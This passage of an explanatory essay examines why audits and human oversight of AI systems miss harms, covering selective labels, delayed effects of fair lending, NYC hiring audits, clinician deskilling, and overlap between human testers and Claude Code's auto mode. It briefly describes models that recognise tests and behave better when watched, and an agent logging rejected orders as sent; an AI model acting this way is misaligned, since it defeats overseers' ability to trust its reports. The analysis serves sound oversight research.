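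Finally, someone has to decide what to measure and what to compare it with. The dispute between Jiang's and Schaeffer's teams over sameness is largely about the comparison. For discrimination, the choice is partly legal. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that people who oversee a hiring system under Article 14 can't simply adopt the developer's statistical definition of fairness, because they must protect applicants' fundamental rights. EU courts have so far relied less on statistics than on the context of each case. A court could therefore find that a system discriminates even though it passed its developer's test.

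Even after the clinic finds the gap, it can't tell from the tally which patients should have had a call. The doctor would still accept each refusal when reviewing it separately. To close the gap, the clinic has to change how the agent treats all borderline requests, for example by having it grant every one or choose at random which to grant.

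## What do audits of outcomes miss?

The clinic can find the gap in its same-day calls only by looking at results across many patients, as an outcome audit does. An auditor can also find harms that appear too late for a rater or reviewer to see, such as dependence on sleeping tablets. But what she can find depends on four choices that someone makes before looking at the results.

Suppose the clinic's manager wants to know whether the prescription agent is safe. She picks a measure (emergency hospital admissions), a population (patients whose tablets the agent renewed), a period (three months) and a comparison (the same three months last year, when nurses handled renewals). She finds 12 admissions per 1,000 patients in both periods and concludes that the agent is as safe as the nurses.

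The manager's audit can miss harms even if all her figures are right. A patient whose tablets make her dizzy every day isn't counted because she hasn't been to hospital. A man has run out of tablets because the agent turned down his request, but the audit covers only patients whose tablets it renewed. Someone else will become dependent in the sixth month. And if last winter's flu was unusually bad, the nurses' patients might have had only 8 admissions per 1,000 this year. If the manager repeats the audit every quarter with the same measure and population, she will still miss the dizzy patient and the man without tablets.

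### Using cost to measure need

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm that affected millions of patients. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. According to *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, lecture slides by Autor (2025) that reproduce part of the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra help automatically. For those above the 55th, their own doctor considered whether they would benefit.

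The developers used the cost of each patient's care in the following year as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. An auditor who used the same measure would have found little wrong, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the researchers also had diagnoses, blood tests and blood-pressure readings, and by those measures the Black patients were considerably sicker. The figure for chronic illnesses below comes from Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

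| Measure, for patients with similar scores | Black patients compared with White patients |
|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 against $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 against $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, among very high-risk patients | 26.3% more |
| Systolic blood pressure | 5.7 mmHg higher |
| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar | 0.6 percentage points higher |

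Cost was misleading because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The system spent less on surgery and specialists for them, but more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for the gap, such as trouble with transport or childcare, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treated Black patients.

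An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were, and ten more years of cost data would not have revealed the fault. To estimate the size of the fault, the researchers simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

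Cost was an understandable choice, because sicker people generally cost more and health systems use these programmes partly to find expensive patients. The clinic's manager could easily make a similar mistake by counting complaints, because patients who need an interpreter may find the complaints form hardest to fill in.

### People who never enter the data

A court learns whether a defendant would have missed his hearing only if the judge releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the general difficulty, which is that earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

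D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls that as a graduate student he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. The company had repayment records only for the people its loan officers had approved, so he could check cases where the AI would have refused someone the officers approved, but not cases where it would have lent to someone they refused.

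Suppose the officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. The AI would have approved 500 of the same people, 40 of whom defaulted, and another 100 whom the officers refused. Its default rate would have been 6.7 per cent (40/600) if all 100 had repaid and 23.3 per cent (140/600) if none had. With a million applicants in the same proportions, the range would be just as wide.

The missing outcomes don't affect everyone equally. D'Amour points out that a lender's records show bad loans, which mainly hurt the lender, but not wrongful refusals, which mainly hurt applicants. In Utah's prescription pilot, an audit of only the completed renewals would leave out roughly three-quarters of requests. It could show whether the AI had renewed the wrong drugs, but not whether patients whose renewals weren't completed got their medicines some other way.

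Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a partial solution called contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. One judge releases 90 per cent of her defendants and another releases 80 per cent. Researchers take everyone the lenient judge released and have a model remove the riskiest until those left make up 80 per cent of all her defendants. They know how these people behaved after release, so they can compare the model's choices with the stricter judge's. But they still learn nothing about the 10 per cent whom the lenient judge detained.

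Checks for discrimination can fail completely when they cover only accepted applicants. A common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that qualified people in different groups have the same chance of acceptance. Among applicants a lender has accepted, that chance is 100 per cent in every group, so the gap is always zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that under two other standards, too, there can be a gap overall even when there is none among accepted applicants.

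An auditor can try to fill the holes by predicting how the refused applicants would have done, but then errors in the predictions affect her result. If she compares the share of each group able to repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₀ × e₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refused, and e is how far the predictions overestimate repayment among those people. Suppose 60 per cent of group 1 and 66 per cent of group 0 could repay, a gap of −6 points. If the lender refused 60 per cent of group 1 and the predictions for the people refused are 10 points too high, group 1's estimated repayment rate rises by 6 points, to 66 per cent. If the predictions for group 0 are accurate, the auditor will measure no gap.

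People can also drop out of the data after a decision. Suppose the agent harms 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients, and 60 of them move to another clinic, while 90 of the other 900 leave for ordinary reasons. The manager reviews the 850 who remain, finds 40 harmed, and reports a rate of 4.7 per cent instead of 10. If nobody follows up with the people who left, she could report a lower rate only because more of the harmed patients had gone.

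### Harm that arrives after the audit

A rule that looks fair on the day a bank applies it can hurt the people it was meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a model of lending to two groups, one of which has lower credit scores on average. If p is a borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change in her score is

change = p × (gain from repaying) − (1 − p) × (loss from defaulting)

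In their simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank makes money only when that chance is above 80 per cent. A bank free to maximize profit would therefore refuse some people who would benefit, but it wouldn't make loans that lower scores on average.

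Suppose a rule requires the bank to lend to the same share of both groups. To comply, it makes 100 extra loans in the poorer group to people with a 60 per cent chance of repaying. An auditor who compares lending rates that month finds them equal. Two years later, 60 of these borrowers have gained 75 points each and 40 have lost 150 each, an average loss of 15 points per borrower.

Liu and colleagues tested such rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and records of defaults over the next 18 to 24 months. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, lending to the same share of each racial group lowered the average score of Black borrowers. This did not happen when a default cost ten times that profit, since a bank facing that risk lends cautiously to everyone. A different rule, equality of opportunity, did not lower the average in either case.

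These results depend on assumed changes in applicants' scores, including the assumption that a refusal has no effect. If being unable to borrow damages people's prospects, the case for lending more is stronger.

A later study, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), found that an early audit can also make a fair policy look worse than it is. The researchers compared lending policies that gave different weights to fairness. On data from before the policies took effect, more fairness always meant lower returns for the lender. But loans change people's later credit scores, and once the researchers counted that, some of the fairer policies were better for at least one side and worse for neither. This can happen when disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point would cost it less in future if it lent to them than if it refused them.

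A later audit can still mislead if it uses the wrong measure. Valdrighi and colleagues found that the share of a lender's decisions that are correct may rise because borrowers have become less creditworthy. Someone who will almost certainly default is easy to refuse correctly.

Waiting longer also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues note that over long periods, changes in the wider economy may outweigh the effect of the lending policy. The auditor then has more complete outcomes but is less able to tell what caused them, and any harm continues while she waits.

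### How much does finding nothing prove?

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 conversations chosen at random and finds no harm. If a share p of all conversations is harmful, the chance of a clean sample of size n is (1 − p)^n. By the usual standard, she can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

Her clean sample of 1,000 is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000. If Utah's 1,250 planned reviews in a group of medicines found no harm, the rate could still be 2.4 in 1,000.

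Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which is 76,000 in every 100 million. At that rate, an auditor who sampled 1,000 conversations would have a 47 per cent chance of seeing no case. She would need to sample about 3,940 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

The 3/n rule also assumes that she recognises harm whenever she sees it. If she recognises only a share s of cases, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). In the greenhouse-gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, reviewers caught 31 per cent of the values that broke the reporting rules. With s at 0.31, a clean sample of 1,000 rules out only harm rates above about 1 per cent. She could estimate s with a seeded test.

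She can find rare harms faster by looking where they are most likely. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, in about one in 300 conversations, and the potential for harm was generally higher where people were more vulnerable. A sample drawn from those conversations would probably contain more cases of harm. But if she found no harm in that sample, she would learn little about everyone else, and she would miss any harm that occurs mainly among people who seem fine.

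### What would have happened otherwise?

The clinic's agent never rings patients two weeks after they start new tablets. Suppose 12 in every 1,000 of them end up in hospital, and a call would have prevented 4 of those admissions. An audit of outcomes can miss the harm caused by not calling, because all 12 look like ordinary illness and nothing in the hospital's records distinguishes the 4 from the other 8.

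Comparing results with an earlier period helps only if little else has changed. Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for harm seemed to rise, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released two new models. The ratings alone can't show whether the models were responsible. The researchers say that different people may have started giving feedback, or that users may have come to trust AI more.

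Whether an auditor finds harm can depend on the comparison they choose. Liu and colleagues distinguish "active harm", where a group's average credit score falls, from "relative harm", where it ends up lower than it would have under ordinary profit-seeking lending. If the average rises by 5 points but would have risen by 10 under profit-seeking lending, an auditor who compares it with last year's average will report an improvement and miss the relative harm.

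Random assignment gives the most reliable comparison, and it can even show whether AI advice changes how many applicants a lender wrongly refuses. D'Amour explains a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to loan officers working alone and another 1,000 to officers with AI advice. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. If the officers working alone approve 500 applicants who repay and those with advice approve 530, the officers with advice must have wrongly refused about 30 fewer. The lender learns this without knowing the total number of wrongful refusals.

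The method assumes that an applicant's chance of repaying doesn't depend on whether the officer had AI advice or on what happened to other applicants. Approving applicants at random would reveal more, because it would show how often people repay when every officer would have refused them. But Valdrighi and colleagues say random decisions raise ethical concerns in cases such as bail, where they would determine whether someone goes to jail.

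To test whether a phone call helps, the clinic could ring a random half of the patients who start new tablets. Under the formula for comparing two groups' approval rates, the clinic would need about 9,700 patients in each half to distinguish 8 admissions per 1,000 from 12. A single clinic would struggle to find that many. The clinic also can't test the call until someone thinks of making it.

### New York City's hiring audits

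Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a new bias audit every year. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, though the city's law sets no minimum.

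In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 of these audits. The audits did reveal some gaps, as 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. But 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants, whom auditors leave out of the calculation.

Suppose a tool selected 50 per cent of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants are of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 women and the ratio is 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio is about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix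 of race and sex as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Some audits had little connection with the employer's own hiring. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when there isn't enough real data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would favour no group on average even if the real tool did.

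The measure can also hide a gap between groups. For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to calculate the share of each group that scored above the median, but an employer might interview only the top 5 per cent. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The impact ratio is about 0.85 at the median but about 0.66 among the top 5 per cent.

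Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies, although nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a company without a published audit hasn't necessarily broken the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is named after this ambiguity.

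The city agency that enforces the law also found few problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review of the agency's work by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The agency had checked 32 published audits and found one breach, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches in the same 32. According to the Comptroller, the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

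The agency relied mainly on complaints to find other breaches, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by ringing the city's hotline about hiring tools. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the agency. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were following the law. The agency has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints. The 17 breaches are potential failures to comply with the law's requirements, so they don't show how many applicants suffered discrimination.

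The city has a similar problem with its own use of AI. In a further review, the state Comptroller noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is an improvement, but the list doesn't show how many tools are missing.

### When the system shapes the evidence

An AI system can also affect the evidence that auditors use to judge it. If the clinic's manager audits only the agent's log, she will never find the rejected orders that the agent logged as sent. She could find them by comparing the log with the pharmacy's records, as long as the agent can't edit those too.

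A system that can't alter outcome records can still shape them, because its decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that if developers train a lending system to show no gap between groups among the people it accepts, it can learn to hide the gap. For example, it might accept only applicants who are almost certain to repay, so that repayment rates look the same in both groups even though one group as a whole has become much less able to repay. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because developers who keep the systems that do well in audits will keep some that merely produce good records along with the good ones.

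Tests before release have a related weakness. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and government institutes reported that some advanced models can tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave better when they do. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 per cent of real jobs, but recognises nine tests out of ten and does no harm in those. Its rate of harm in testing will be 0.1 per cent. More tests of the same kind will measure that rate more precisely, but won't bring it closer to 1 per cent. If the model recognises every test, its results will be identical to those of a harmless model, so this is a blind spot in the strict sense.

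Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real jobs, but they can't easily be sure that a model hasn't noticed some remaining difference. An auditor who samples real jobs after they are finished largely avoids this problem, as long as the model can't predict which jobs she will pick, but any harm she finds has already happened.

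## What happens when the harm is to the overseer's own skill or judgement?

All five forms of oversight depend on a person with sound judgement. Working with an AI system can weaken that judgement, and the person who ought to notice the decline is the one whose judgement has weakened. Suppose the clinic's doctor used to spot 90 per cent of dangerous drug interactions. The agent now checks for them before it proposes an order, so she rarely has to, and after a year she spots only 60 per cent on her own. She feels as competent as ever, because nobody tells her about the ones she misses.

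### How the loss looks in each channel

If the doctor records new demonstrations, the next version of the agent may copy her mistakes, just as it could copy the nurse's habits. Older recordings can't reveal the loss because they were made before it happened.

Her corrections are ambiguous, because their number depends on two things at once:

corrections = agent's errors × share of errors she catches

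Suppose the agent makes 100 dangerous errors in its first year and she corrects 90, but in the second year she corrects only 60. The agent may have improved, making about 67 errors of which she still caught 90 per cent, or it may have made 100 again and she missed 40. About 7 dangerous orders reach patients in the first case and 40 in the second, but the manager sees 60 corrections either way and will probably conclude that the agent is getting better. A fall in the number of orders she vetoes is ambiguous for the same reason.

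In pairwise approval, the doctor might compare two summaries of a patient's medicines, a long one that explains a drug interaction and a short one that leaves it out. If she has forgotten why the interaction matters, she may prefer the short one, and developers will conclude that such warnings are clutter.

An outcome audit measures harm to patients, not the doctor's remaining skill, so its results will look fine as long as the agent catches nearly everything. An auditor could detect the loss of skill by testing the doctor with the agent switched off, but the auditor would have to think of running that test.

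### Bainbridge's plant operators

The problem is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in factories and power plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. That operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual to control. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and she worried that they were "riding on their skills", which their successors would never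 have had.

Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a leak, for instance, holds the readings steady until it no longer can. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

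The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of examinations prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen, and it was on or off depending on the date. The study covered 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and compared roughly three months before AI was introduced with three months after.

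| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study did not report whether the doctors noticed the fall, but it would have been hard for them to notice. They averaged about 34 unaided examinations each in the second period. A doctor doing that many would find something in about ten of them at the old rate and about eight at the new one. By the formula for comparing two groups' approval rates, she would need about 820 examinations before the change and 820 after it to detect the fall reliably, which at her pace means six years of records on each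 side.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload might explain the result. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also fell furthest, which would be expected if those rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths, though advanced adenomas were too rare in the study to confirm this.

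Osmani also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while AI was helping them. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a changed habit is probably easier to reverse than a lost skill.

A later trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. For less experienced doctors,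 it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, and only the rise while the AI was on remained significant after adjustment.

This weakens the case for rapid, general deskilling without ruling it out. The margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall of about five points, and the measure excludes small adenomas, which the Polish study counted. There was also no group of trainees who never used AI, so nobody knows whether the less experienced doctors would have improved more without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Budzyń's team called that study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it.

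### Why results look good while the AI is on

Before they ever used AI, doctors at the Polish centres found something in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After it arrived, the same doctors found something in 25.3 per cent with the AI on and 22.4 per cent with it off. To a centre manager who looked only at the later figures, the software would seem to help, and the earlier, higher rate would go unnoticed. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent could be chance, but the manager would not know to investigate it.

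Random assignment doesn't solve this if the same doctors work both with and without AI. If using AI makes them worse on the days without it, the comparison overstates the AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit found in earlier trials. A fairer comparison would include doctors who had never used the software.

### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

People can also fail to build a skill in the first place, as Bainbridge feared later generations of operators would. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school.

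In the experiment described in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), each of four 90-minute sessions began with a teacher explaining a topic. Pupils then practised it and took an exam without books or computers. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their textbooks and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version of that chatbot. The tutoring version was given the correct solutions and instructed to offer hints instead of answers.

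| Practised with | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Most pupils who used the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, which it got right only 51 per cent of the time. A teacher who marked only their practice work would still have thought they were doing well. These pupils also wrongly believed they had learned as much as the others. Those who used the tutoring chatbot thought they had done better than the textbook group, but they had done about the same.

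Because pupils were randomly assigned, this experiment gives stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it tests a narrower claim. The exam came straight after practice, so it measured what pupils had just learned, not whether they had lost anything they already knew. The two chatbots also differed in two ways, so the experiment can't separate the harm of copying answers from the harm of copying wrong ones. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would largely remove the harm from wrong answers but might make copying more tempting. Other experiments have found that students learn more with AI, especially when they do the writing themselves and use AI to explain ideas.

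### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's problem now applies to AI agents: "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiments.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers also became distant from the code they had to review. This is evidence that they took shortcuts, which people may do without having lost any ability.

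The evidence that abilities decline comes mainly from other research. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of work on automation, including Bainbridge's, and on studies of chatbots and other AI tools. One of these studies found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model to write essays. We might expect that in anyone doing less of the work, so it doesn't show lasting damage.

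Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves plans that sound fluent, and developers treat her approvals as a sign of success. Training then favours confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer less likely to look closely. Each step is plausible, and the earlier experiments on persuasive wrong answers support parts of the loop. However, they cite no experiment that follows the whole loop.

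Their evidence therefore doesn't fully support their slogan. Most of the studies measure effects on people who use AI, and far fewer follow people whose job is to check it. Mitchell and colleagues reply in effect that the two roles have merged, because the person who gives a coding agent a task is usually also the one who approves its actions. That is true of a programmer, but less true of a doctor who reviews an agent's orders and still treats patients herself.

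### When the system changes what a person wants

Testing the doctor with the agent switched off can reveal a lost skill, because there is a right answer about whether two drugs interact. No such test can detect a change in her idea of good care. Suppose she used to insist on speaking to patients before renewing certain drugs, but after a year of one-click approvals she finds the calls a waste of time. Her feedback will favour the agent whether she has learned that the calls rarely changed anything or has just got used to convenience.

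Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of a person should judge a system that can change her. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. As he is now, Bob values this at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he values each further step at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0 and each step counts according to what Bob wants at the time, the total over H steps is

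−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

This is positive whenever H is more than 2, so a system that plans three steps ahead will convert Bob. He will be satisfied with the result, like the chatbot users who rated conversations highly after adopting false beliefs.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a difficulty with each.

| Who or what should judge? | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at each moment | It can pay to turn her into someone easier to please |
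| The person as she is at the end | Any influence counts as good if she ends up approving of it |
| The person as she was at the start | She can't change her mind, and may end up miserable in pursuit of an old goal |
| The versions of her that would have existed without the AI | The system has no reason to help her become wiser than she would have been anyway |
| The person at each moment, but the AI must not change her | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
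| The person now, with no weight on the future | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay |
| One version chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

They compare ordinary RLHF to the second answer, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. Asking the person again later doesn't necessarily help. If the clinic retrains its agent every year on the doctor's latest choices, she will confirm the preferences she acquired from the previous version.

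The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how the third answer, which looks safest, can fail. Derek longs to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and he hates being one. The assistant keeps pushing him to write because it still serves the earlier Derek, who no longer exists and so can't object.

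The same numbers could describe Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist or a man who dreads piano lessons and comes to love them. We might say the conspiracy theorist is the wrong version of Bob to ask, yet many people would trust the later version of the piano student. The difference is whether the influence was legitimate, which the numbers don't record.

These invented examples prove that each answer can fail, but they don't show how often it would. They also assume that we know what every version of the person wants and what she would have become without the AI, which is harder to know in real cases. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

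### When is giving up a skill a fair trade?

Few office workers can do long division quickly now that they have calculators, but hardly anyone thinks this has harmed them. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the Polish result "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate more on seeing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what she finds. They regard this as unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

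Some loss of unaided skill would be worth accepting even if only detection counted. If AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, the average gain in a review of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors who started at 28.4 per cent would reach 36.5 per cent with the AI on. If their unaided rate then fell to 22.4 per cent, patients as a group would still benefit as long as the AI was on for more than about 43 per cent of examinations. With the Polish study's own figures, patients as a group would not benefit however often the AI was used, because doctors found less with it on than they had before it arrived.

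AI may also build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The evidence is weak because the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, but the effect was in the opposite direction to the Polish result. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey also shows that a different design can avoid most of the harm.

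Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it works. The comparison with calculators has a related weakness, because people hardly ever need to check a calculator, but the clinic keeps its doctor in the process specifically to catch the agent's mistakes. Losing the ability to catch them is a harm even on days when the agent makes none.

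Several kinds of evidence would help show whether a loss of skill is a harm or a reasonable trade-off. Researchers could randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided. They could also test whether doctors catch errors planted in work they are asked to check, since doing a task and checking someone else's work are different skills. If performance recovered after a few weeks of practice, the loss would matter much less. A hospital could then compare the cost of that practice with what the AI saves, taking into account what happens when the AI breaks down.

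To check whether the agent has changed the doctor's preferences, the clinic could ask her, before she starts using it, which changes in her practice she would regard as a loss. A year later, it could show her those answers, give her a month without the agent and ask again. If she still thinks the phone calls are a waste of time, and can point to patients' records that support her, she has probably learned something. If she wants the calls back, her approval during the year was poor evidence that the change had been good for her or her patients.

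## Does combining forms of oversight close the gaps?

Since each form of oversight misses different harms, the clinic could use several at once. How much this helps depends heavily on whether the checks miss the same things. Suppose the clinic's doctor misses 20 per cent of harmful orders, and a second doctor who reads the same files also misses 20 per cent. The share that gets past both is

joint miss rate = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

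If the second doctor misses 20 per cent of the orders her colleague missed, the same rate as for any other orders, the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If she misses all of them, the joint rate is 0.2 × 1, or 20 per cent, and her check catches no additional orders.

Suppose that 15 of every 100 harmful orders look harmless in the file because the test result that shows the danger is in another hospital's computer. Two doctors who check the same file will each miss all 15, plus 5 of the other 85. Even if their misses among the 85 are independent, about 15.3 orders will get past both of them, and adding more doctors with the same file can't bring that below 15. A pharmacist who misses 60 per cent of harmful orders would help more than the second doctor if she works from different records and so misses orders independently of the first. She would catch 8 of the 20 that the first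 doctor missed, leaving 12.

### How far did people and auto mode overlap?

Anthropic's test of planted commands provides real data for this calculation, because 1,053 testers and Claude Code's auto mode judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

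| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that auto mode caught (137 of 937), but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed (6 of 116). If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such studies, assuming each command is a separate trial.

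The most likely explanation for the overlap is that some commands looked less alarming than others, both to people and to the model. But the testers added so little mainly because they caught so few commands of any kind. Adding them to auto mode cuts the share of commands that get through from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. If the testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, the share would still have been 9.5 per cent.

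One study can't show how much the two checks overlap in general. All the planted commands looked dangerous, so the figures don't cover hidden harms. Anthropic doesn't break the results down by type of command, so the 116 misses could come mostly from a few types. The testers also judged every request themselves, but a reviewer who knows that software has already checked a command might read it less carefully, or more carefully if she sees only the doubtful ones.

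Combining checks also adds false alarms. If either of two checks can block a command, and each wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless commands, together they could wrongly block up to 10 per cent.

### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

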